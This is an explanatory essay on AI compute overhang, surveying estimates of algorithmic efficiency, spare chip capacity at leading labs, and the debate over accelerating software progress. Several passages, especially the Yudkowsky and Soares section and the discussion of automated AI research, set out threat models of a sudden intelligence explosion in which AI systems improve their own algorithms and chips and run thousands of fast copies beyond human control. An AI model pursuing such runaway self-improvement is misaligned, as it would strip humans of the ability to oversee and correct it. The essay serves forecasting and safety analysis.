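The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, who grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a composite of benchmarks. For each capability level, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to measure how fast the compute requirement fell. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the slopes, and the median is 16-fold. When a reader suggested that a few unusual models had inflated the result, Scher replied that the requirement still fell about 16-fold to 26-fold at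 capability levels without those models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | Includes some post-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
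| Ho (2026), overall judgement | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The ranges overlap so much that the studies hardly contradict one another. They are wide partly because data is scarce. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to track a trend for long. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that efficiency improves 5¹²-fold a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

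The statistical models also rest on doubtful assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

The studies also measure different kinds of progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when holding training data and model size fixed. Ho suspects that most of the measured gain comes from better data, including text written by other AI models. Distillation can make the gain look especially large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT but used 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, which DistilBERT depended on.

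This matters for the argument about sudden jumps because Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Fast catch-up progress means that dangerous abilities spread quickly and that any fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective every year, a concern Barnett (2026) raises in *The Closing Window*. But it is a poor guide to how far a leading developer could advance with the chips it has, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from.

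### Prices fall faster than efficiency improves

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of using AI to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

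These are the costs of running a finished model, and algorithms are only one reason they fall. Chips also improve, and competition forces companies to cut profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. A reader of their article pointed out that investors also subsidise prices by funding companies that lose money.

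*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell fivefold to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition, it looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year that it attributed to algorithms.

The difference between price drops and gains in algorithmic efficiency affects the overhang for running models, meaning how many copies of a model existing chips could run. If prices fall 13-fold in a year but the algorithms become only three times as efficient, a developer can run three times as many copies on the chips it already has. The rest of the price drop comes from newer chips and lower profit margins, which don't increase the number of copies the old chips can run.

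*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that *The Price of Progress*, Ho's 2024 paper and a guess by Dario Amodei all put algorithmic progress at about threefold or fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models and Ho's paper measured the compute needed to train them.

### A few large gains that need scale

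A threefold yearly gain could consist of dozens of small improvements or one large one every few years. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing the newer components of a small Transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, while Ho's 2024 paper implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

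Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that much of the missing gain could come from scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Another gain came from a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. They had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this was worth little in small runs but 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023. All the improvements that worked equally well at every scale added only 2.6-fold:

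352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total in logarithmic terms. Spread over the whole period, the total comes to about 2.1-fold a year.

There is little reason for confidence in the exact total, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the projection to 2023 spans several orders of magnitude. Ho's review gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ operations, but it quotes figures from before the paper was revised. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have put much less work into scaling them. But the Transformer's advantage did grow within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the finding that scale matters is better supported than the size of the gain.

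A smaller set of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and a team at the University of Chicago compared improvements that help at any scale with improvements that need a lot of compute. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, sped up training on the small networks of 2016 and is still common. Multi-query attention saves memory when a model refers to earlier text. It seemed to offer little when it was introduced in 2019, because researchers tested it mostly on small models with memory to spare, but it became important as models grew.

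Josephson's team tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Layer normalisation and two other improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention gave no training gain at this size. The team estimated from other published work that the Transformer's advantage is 10-fold to 50-fold or more at large scale. Josephson guesses that methods needing a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. But the team ran its experiments at only one model size, and sorted the methods partly by reading about where developers had used them.

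These findings support the second premise of the argument for a sudden jump, that a new method keeps improving with extra compute. They also show that such a gain can arrive gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, the year it appeared, and reached several hundredfold only as developers enlarged their training runs over the next six years.

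Scale-dependent methods also make progress harder to measure. According to Gundlach and colleagues, if a developer trains a series of ever larger Transformers by the same method, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Some of the gains counted as better algorithms in the yearly estimates may therefore come from using more chips.

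Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Data improvements could also depend on scale, but there is little evidence either way.

In older fields, software seems to have improved in smaller steps. A 2013 review by Katja Grace, summarised in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, covered chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware did, mostly through small improvements that accumulated fairly smoothly over the years. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to measure progress where it is fast.

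### Modern chess programs on old computers

One way to look for a past overhang is to run new chess software on old machines. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how small a computer could have done the same with a modern program.

The program was Stockfish 8, which has a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 follow-up, hippke reports that it still reached about 3,000 with the computing power of an ordinary 1997 PC. It played at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC of a kind already sold in 1994. Hippke concluded that the overhang in chess was about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

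In 1994, people already owned computers that could have matched the world chess champion with the right program. But chess programs improved over many years rather than jumping to Stockfish's level in 1994. A large gap between current software and the best possible software means a large jump is possible, but the gap may still close slowly.

Modern programs may also owe part of their strength to modern hardware. Hippke found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than traditional ones do. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed a fuller test, which would run a champion program from 1995 and a recent one on hardware from both periods. If the new program's lead were much larger on new hardware, some of the apparent progress would come from adapting to bigger computers and could not have been made in 1994, before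 those computers existed.

Hippke also guessed that future algorithms would use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better. This is only an analogy from chess, which has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, and a program that plays it well can ignore everything else.

### A method unlike today's

All these measurements cover methods already discovered. They can't rule out Steven Byrnes's view that a brain-like learning algorithm could reach human level on a single consumer graphics card, because Byrnes expects that algorithm to come from a different line of research. Barnett also lists new and far more efficient kinds of AI among the ways governments could lose control of AI development, but calls this speculative.

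Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from the switch to the Transformer. This supports Byrnes in one respect, since it shows that a single discovery can be worth more than years of refinement. But the Transformer needed large amounts of compute to show most of its advantage, which counts against Byrnes, whose method would need very little. If progress continues to come from methods like the Transformer, the most dangerous discoveries will be those that can use a large stock of chips, but if Byrnes is right, even a small developer could produce a sudden jump in capability.

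### How much compute is spare

Very little compute is spare in the sense of standing idle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That was a little under 40% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Much of the rest ran other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

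Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total spending from the companies' IPO prospectuses and estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each released model's training compute into chip-hours and applying an assumed hourly price.

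These figures allow a rough estimate of the overhang for training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development. If final training runs took a tenth of the research and development half, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of the company's compute for the year. OpenAI's stock of chips grew fourfold during 2025, so a three-month run on every chip it had at the end of the year would use nearly half as much compute as the company had in all of 2025. That is about nine times the compute of all its final runs that year combined, and a larger multiple of any one of them.

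OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and halt every experiment to close a ninefold gap, which is nearly one order of magnitude. If it had stopped only its research, the gap would have been between fourfold and fivefold. Both gaps are far smaller than the hundredfold gap in the worked example.

The gap between OpenAI's total research compute and the compute used for its final training runs probably grew in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learned to scale up post-training.

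Over time, the leading companies will find it harder to take chips from the rest of the industry. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock each year, while the world total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production. According to a November 2026 update in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year.

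There is much more room to run copies of a finished model. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. If a copy needs eight chips, the 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could run more than 200,000 copies, each handling many requests at once. Another Epoch AI update found that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in operations, rose 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents grew faster because it also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

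### What happened after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared only months earlier. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model that took unusually little compute to train. Josephson reports that V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on more powerful chips. DeepSeek reduced the compute needed by using a more compact form of attention, less precise arithmetic where precision mattered little, and a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Josephson classes DeepSeek's most important methods as ones that work best at scale.

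In a passage that Josephson quotes, Amodei argued that companies use efficiency gains to train smarter models, and so tend to spend more on training. If developers had a fixed goal, an elevenfold saving would instead let them buy fewer chips.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, as it had in 2024. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew about 70% in 2025, and they planned similar growth for 2026. This growth would be expected if Amodei is right, but it was already under way before R1, so DeepSeek may have had little to do with it. There is no sign in this episode that an efficiency gain leaves chips unused for long.

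Rival developers also learned quickly from one another. Denain and Wu describe how followers catch up by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, and training on its outputs. Sometimes followers only need to learn that something is possible. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train on them. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so fast copying had not let the followers overtake the leaders.

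DeepSeek's release therefore supports the premise that developers adopt good methods quickly. It is weaker evidence about sudden jumps in capability, because the leading American companies may already have had comparable methods. If so, they would have gained much less than elevenfold from DeepSeek's.

### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems took over AI research, a developer could suddenly have millions of researchers but no more chips for their experiments. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is about how much faster research could then go. Forethought's analysis uses a formula that economists apply to production with two inputs:

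Y = (α L^ρ + (1 − α) K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, L is research labour, and K is the compute for experiments. All three equal 1 at the start. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, extra researchers can fully make up for missing compute. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the pace of research even if the other is plentiful.

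Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. With a negative ρ, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the pace of research can never exceed

(1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6. Ten times as many researchers would make research 2.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many would make it 3.9 times as fast.

The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. With α still at 0.5, it is 2 if ρ is −1 and about 100 if ρ is −0.15. Published values of ρ cover roughly this range, but they come mostly from other industries, and nobody has seen an industry multiply its workforce a thousandfold while its equipment stayed the same. Even a sixfold speed-up would bring large gains at first. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, six years of progress in one year would improve them about 730-fold (3⁶), unless new ideas became harder to find.

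People who expect a higher ceiling argue that AI researchers would need less compute for each discovery because they could design more informative experiments and abandon failures sooner. Better algorithms could also let the same chips run more experiments at any given level of capability, so K would effectively rise even if nobody bought more chips.

The main difficulty for this view is that small experiments may not reveal methods whose benefits depend on scale. Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that experiments at leading companies are small only compared with their final runs. These experiments may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than researchers had a few years ago.

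Ho thinks that earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion contain two errors. Many are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, when tenfold may be closer, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. They also count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, and fixing that has the opposite effect. On balance Ho became more sceptical of an explosion, but still gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year.

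Training the improved model can also be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, automated researchers might invent far better algorithms that help little until the developer gets more chips.

Spare compute would loosen both limits. In the formula, doubling K doubles the ceiling. A developer that splits its chips evenly between serving customers and doing research could therefore raise a sixfold ceiling to about 11-fold by moving all of them to research. It could also begin a larger training run without waiting for new chips. On these assumptions, a developer that already puts nearly all its compute into research and training would have much less room for a sudden acceleration than one with many chips to divert.

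## The case for using up spare compute early

A developer already using nearly all its chips for research and training has little spare compute for a sudden acceleration. Some people therefore want AI software to advance quickly while chips are still scarce. They accept that AGI would come sooner, but they expect progress to be slower and smoother once AI becomes dangerous, when they think extra time would help most.

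### Late software and abundant hardware

Shulman and Sandberg made this case in 2010 in response to forecasts based on hardware. Several well-known AI researchers had argued that processors more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades. They concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, because people can have fast computers without knowing how to program intelligence.

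Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. Sandberg noted in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. If software is the bottleneck, AI will arrive late, when there is already a hardware overhang. People who think AI is a long way off because the software is hard should therefore also expect it to arrive more suddenly.

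The direct ways to shrink such an overhang are to find the software sooner or to slow the hardware. Sandberg reasoned that if the limits on software were easy to remove, somebody would already have done it. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but asked who would want that. He also thought people had little incentive to maintain extensive protections against a breakthrough that seemed unlikely.

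Sandberg's other suggestion was to work harder on brain emulation, scanning a human brain and simulating it in detail on a computer. He thought this depended more on hardware, so emulations might arrive while computing power was still a limit. But if the neuroscience proved to be the hard part, there would be a hardware overhang for emulations too. Emulation research might also provide the insights needed to build AI. Sandberg thought this would be relatively good news, because the AI would then come early.

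Slowing hardware progress and speeding up software progress both narrow the gap between the hardware that exists and the hardware AI needs. Slowing hardware may be harder, but it has the advantage of not bringing AI closer. Anyone who chooses to speed up software therefore has to show that a smoother takeoff is worth having less time before AI arrives.

### OpenAI's argument in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He considered AGI arriving early or late, with a slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was safest. Early AGI seemed to make coordination easier and would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment.

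Altman made this argument in one sentence. Hadshar and Lintz tried to set it out in full in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), although neither worked at OpenAI or fully agreed with the conclusion. They argued that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, but conceded that a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still.

One reason to use up spare compute early was that coordination might become harder. In 2023 only a handful of companies worked at the frontier. All were Western, most acknowledged the risks, and they needed so much compute that outsiders could tell who was building advanced AI. Hadshar and Lintz thought any of this could change. They also thought the overhang might be low in 2023 compared with later years, when new chip technology, a rush of investment or the end of a ban on large training runs might suddenly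 increase the compute available.

They also argued that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Governments tend to regulate in response to what they can see, and the public learns to live with AI by using it. On this view, a leading company might do well to use up the available overhang even if that brought AGI sooner.

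Whether the overhang was low in 2023 depends on which kind of overhang Altman meant. The world had far fewer AI chips than it has now, so developers could have run fewer copies of a new AGI. But they could still afford much larger training runs, so if AGI had arrived that year, they could have trained a bigger one, limited mainly by how fast they could get chips.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Altman's post also criticized the coordination argument. The commenter agreed that an early AGI might make coordination easier, but only if companies were trying to coordinate, and thought that OpenAI had done the opposite by releasing ChatGPT and intensifying the race between developers.

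Another commenter, replying to Hadshar and Lintz, objected that companies can choose whether to accelerate but can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter imagined two worlds. In one, fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so the chance is 50% if companies accelerate and 5% if they don't. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

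With these figures, acceleration is the better choice unless the first world is at least about 98% likely. But this result depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration would raise the chance of survival tenfold in the second world. If it raised the chance only from 5% to 6%, and the two worlds were equally likely, the two policies would be equally good.

### A test for trading time now for time later

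Paul Christiano quantified the tradeoff in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He mainly discussed whether to publish what evaluators learn about AI systems, and asked how much harm it would do if publication sped up work on AI agents. Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, a little more money could bring a large improvement. He compared such neglected improvements to dry tinder because investment would increase quickly as soon as the incentives grew.

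Making the easy improvements now leaves fewer of them for a later rush of investment. Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress in 2023 by one day, slower progress later would offset half a day of that gain, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

Let c be the number of days given back, and let v be the value of a later day compared with a day now. Speeding up by one day costs one present day and returns c later days, each worth v present days. The net effect is

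c × v − 1

so speeding up helps only if c × v is greater than 1. The total time before dangerous AI still shrinks by 1 − c days.

Christiano guessed that, for technical safety work, a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. He expected a larger difference for policy. He thought one extra day in 2023 was already far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and that the value of a day would double several more times. The table gives results for v = 2 and v = 4.

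| Days given back (c) | Total time lost | v needed to break even | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | No value is enough | −1 day | −1 day |
| 0.5 | 0.5 days | 2 | 0 | +1 day |
| 0.9 | 0.1 days | 1.1 | +0.8 days | +2.6 days |

Net effects are measured in days of 2023. With Christiano's main guesses, speeding up breaks even. If every value of c from 0 to 0.9 were equally likely, the average would be 0.45, and a v of 2 would give a net loss of 0.1 days. Christiano therefore said the overhang argument left him ambivalent about whether to speed agents up or slow them down.

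The returned days also have to come at the right time. If progress slows in 2025 but AI does not become dangerous until 2030, the extra half day is worth little more than the day it replaced. And if AI becomes dangerous before the slowdown begins, the half day comes too late to help people prepare.

### Why software may give time back and hardware may not

In a footnote, Christiano pointed out that c must average zero over all forms of progress. If researchers, chipmakers and investors all moved ahead by one day, AI would reach every later stage exactly one day earlier and nobody would get any time back. So c can be positive for one kind of progress only if it is negative for another.

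He expected c to be higher where investment is low, because those areas can expand more easily later. A neglected area would catch up anyway once money arrived, so an early improvement there saves less time in the long run. He thought c was probably above zero for all software progress and for investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute.

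A negative c means that speeding up progress now also speeds it up later. If c were −0.5 for chip production, speeding up progress by a day now would speed it up by another half day later, for a net loss of 2 days at a v of 2. A negative c seems plausible here because chips and factories stay in use for years, and the chips can run whatever software comes next.

But Christiano distinguished buying chips from improving their supply. If AI companies bought every available chip in 2023, they could train bigger models the following year. They would then have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to produce more before the next increase, and the one after that would require new factories. Heavy spending on existing chips can therefore bring progress forward and slow it later, as long as it doesn't cause the industry to build factories sooner.

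Christiano thought the risk would have been lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. Spending could not have grown much further, so more progress would have required a great deal of human labour. AI would also have taken up a much larger share of the world's hardware, leaving less for running extra copies of it, and an intelligence explosion might have gone several times more slowly.

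Christiano did not think the same reasoning justified speeding up in 2023. By then society was investing much more in understanding AI and adapting to it, so the time before the dangerous period had become more valuable. AI was also on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude. He thought further acceleration was harmful in expectation, though less harmful than people would conclude if they ignored how it would slow progress later.

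He was more favourable to agents, partly for reasons unrelated to overhangs. The agents he had in mind break a task into steps that people can read and check, so they may be safer than a larger model with the same abilities. Even so, he strongly discouraged trying to improve safety by accelerating agents. Researchers who wanted more capable AI would look for the same improvements anyway, so a safety researcher who joined them would add little. If existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, he thought the priority would be to slow progress beyond GPT-4 and get useful work out of the models people already had.

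The overhang argument is weaker still for algorithmic efficiency. Christiano thought overhang mattered more for agents than for making language models more efficient. Developers were already spending heavily on efficiency, which left less neglected work for later investors to pick up. He gave no value of c for efficiency research, but if it is below the 0.5 he guessed for agents, the research fails the test at a v of 2. Efficiency research also lacks the separate safety advantage he saw in agents.

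*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) sets a stricter standard. It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard faster public progress as obviously bad and demand much stronger evidence before making an exception. Avoiding overhangs is one of the reasons it rejects as insufficient. In practice, its position on deliberately speeding up AI differs little from Christiano's, since he also advised against it.

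### Thresholds, copies and years of safety work

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that keeping all the chips in use would not guarantee gradual progress, because intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence, for example, was gradual on a human timescale but very quick on an evolutionary one. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. They see plenty of room for such gains in efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human being uses about as much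 as a large light bulb.

Supporters of early progress can reply that scarce chips would at least slow such a process. With less compute, fewer experiments and fewer AI systems doing research can run, which is partly why Christiano expected a slower explosion in his 2012 example. Early software progress also leaves less room for later software progress. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁰ operations of effective compute. If the largest training run uses 10²⁸ operations when AGI arrives, the algorithms must be 100 times as efficient as the reference method. If that run uses only 10²⁷, they must be 1,000 times as efficient, which leaves one order of magnitude less to gain before any fixed limit on efficiency.

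One order of magnitude may not matter much, however. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains may remain after AI can fully automate AI research, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress. If efficiency research had already used up one of these, the rest would still allow a very large jump, though a shortage of compute for experiments might make it more gradual.

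Yudkowsky and Soares also raise the problem that the chips used to train an AGI become free to run copies of it once training ends. The best reply is that the number of copies also depends on how many chips exist, and an AGI built earlier would have fewer to run on.

Efficiency research weakens that reply, because it can also reduce the number of chips each copy needs. Suppose better algorithms bring AGI forward to a time when there are a tenth as many chips. If each copy also needs a tenth as many, the number of copies stays the same. The number falls tenfold only if the new algorithms save compute in training but not in running. Early efficiency research therefore reduces an overhang most when it improves only training efficiency, but training and running efficiency often improve together.

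Yudkowsky and Soares's remaining objection is that nobody is close to knowing how to grow an AI system that reliably cares about what its makers want. Developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them part by part. Soares has argued that solving this problem takes serial effort, meaning that some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones, so more researchers or more powerful models would not let people do twenty years of such work in two.

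In Christiano's terms, this is a claim that v is close to 1. If a solution needs a certain number of years of sequential work, an early year counts as much as a late one, and c would have to exceed 1 for the trade to be worthwhile. Christiano's highest estimate of c was 0.9. People who favour the trade reply that much of the early work will turn out to address the wrong systems. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post thought time during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research as earlier time, because the field had been nearly stuck before GPT-3.5 and some of its early assumptions had proved wrong.

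Both sides are probably right about some of the work. A theory of how goals form during training might take decades to develop however capable the best models are, but nobody can test a monitoring method on a model that does not exist yet. The trade looks better to people who expect safety to come mostly from experiments on powerful models than to people who think it depends on a theory that researchers have barely begun.

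### A second-order effect

RobertM, a LessWrong user, made a more general objection in *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024). The post is about pauses in AI development, but the objection also applies to speeding it up. A speed-up directly makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, while the time people may get back later is a second-order effect. RobertM thinks people should assume that second-order effects are smaller than direct ones until someone has examined the details.

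Christiano's test makes the kind of detailed comparison that RobertM asks for, and it shows how the second-order effect could outweigh the first-order one. With a c of 0.5, people get back only half the lost time, but they still gain if each later day is worth three earlier ones. RobertM's objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it does mean that people who want to accelerate have to justify their values of c and v. So far, the main support for both is Christiano's judgement.

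RobertM also thinks developers are unlikely to use up a large overhang within months, since they would need more supporting software and experienced staff as well as more chips. Suppose steady progress would have given safety researchers two years with increasingly powerful models. After a late start, they would lose much of that time if developers got through the same range of capabilities in a few months, but none of it if building clusters and debugging large training runs still took two years.

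His remaining point is that chips, algorithms, staff and supporting infrastructure all depend on demand, so they would all grow more slowly during a pause. Commenters replied that chipmakers also sell to gamers and to companies that run existing models, so hardware would keep improving. A speed-up could have the opposite effect by raising demand. If a striking success in software persuades investors to pay for more chips, c falls and could become negative.

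### Altman's plan to build more chips

In February 2024, a year after Altman's post, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), Garrison Lovely argued that this contradicted Altman's reason for building AGI quickly. Altman had said an early AGI would be safer because less compute would be available, but he was now trying to greatly increase the supply. Lovely did not expect him to raise the full amount, but noted that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

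In a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter quoted two bloggers. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the plan invalidated OpenAI's entire justification for its strategy, since Altman could not call for huge investment in hardware and also cite a hardware overhang as a reason to hurry. Scott Alexander had the impression that OpenAI cared about safety only as far as it was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible.

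One commenter defended Altman by arguing that a person who gives substantial weight to the people alive today might accept some risk to bring them the benefits of AI sooner. The commenter added that most people are less concerned with the far future than effective altruists are. Another suggested that Altman wanted OpenAI to have chips its competitors lacked, so that it would have more control at critical moments. Others replied that he seemed to want many new factories around the world, which would spread chips more widely and could supply OpenAI's competitors.

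These defences may explain why Altman wanted more chips, but they don't support the overhang argument. Wanting the benefits of AI sooner is a reason to hurry whether or not there is an overhang. A company that wants a lead in chips is asking people to trust it with more spare compute, whereas the 2023 argument was that there should be less.

The argument for using up spare compute early would be stronger if new chips went into use as soon as factories made them, because compute use would then grow steadily and spare chips would not pile up. This could keep the largest actual training run close to the largest possible one. It would not limit how many copies of a finished model the chips could run.

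Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument an excuse, and think Altman showed it was hollow when he rushed to build more computing hardware. His rush to build hardware is a good reason to doubt that the argument guided OpenAI's decisions, but it has no bearing on whether Shulman and Sandberg were right in 2010. Someone who accepted their reasoning would have wanted Altman to improve software and leave chip production alone.

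### The argument after the chip boom

Shulman and Sandberg treated hardware as something that improves at its own pace while people look for the right software. Since 2022, success in software has itself paid for much of the hardware. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the growth in the world's AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at a factor of 1,000, with capacity now doubling every seven months. (A thousandfold rise by mid-2026 works out at a doubling about every five months, so growth must have been faster earlier if both figures are right.)

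Capacity could grow so fast because the chip industry was already huge. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. So there was an overhang in chip production as well as in chips, and the success of language models gave the industry a reason to use it.

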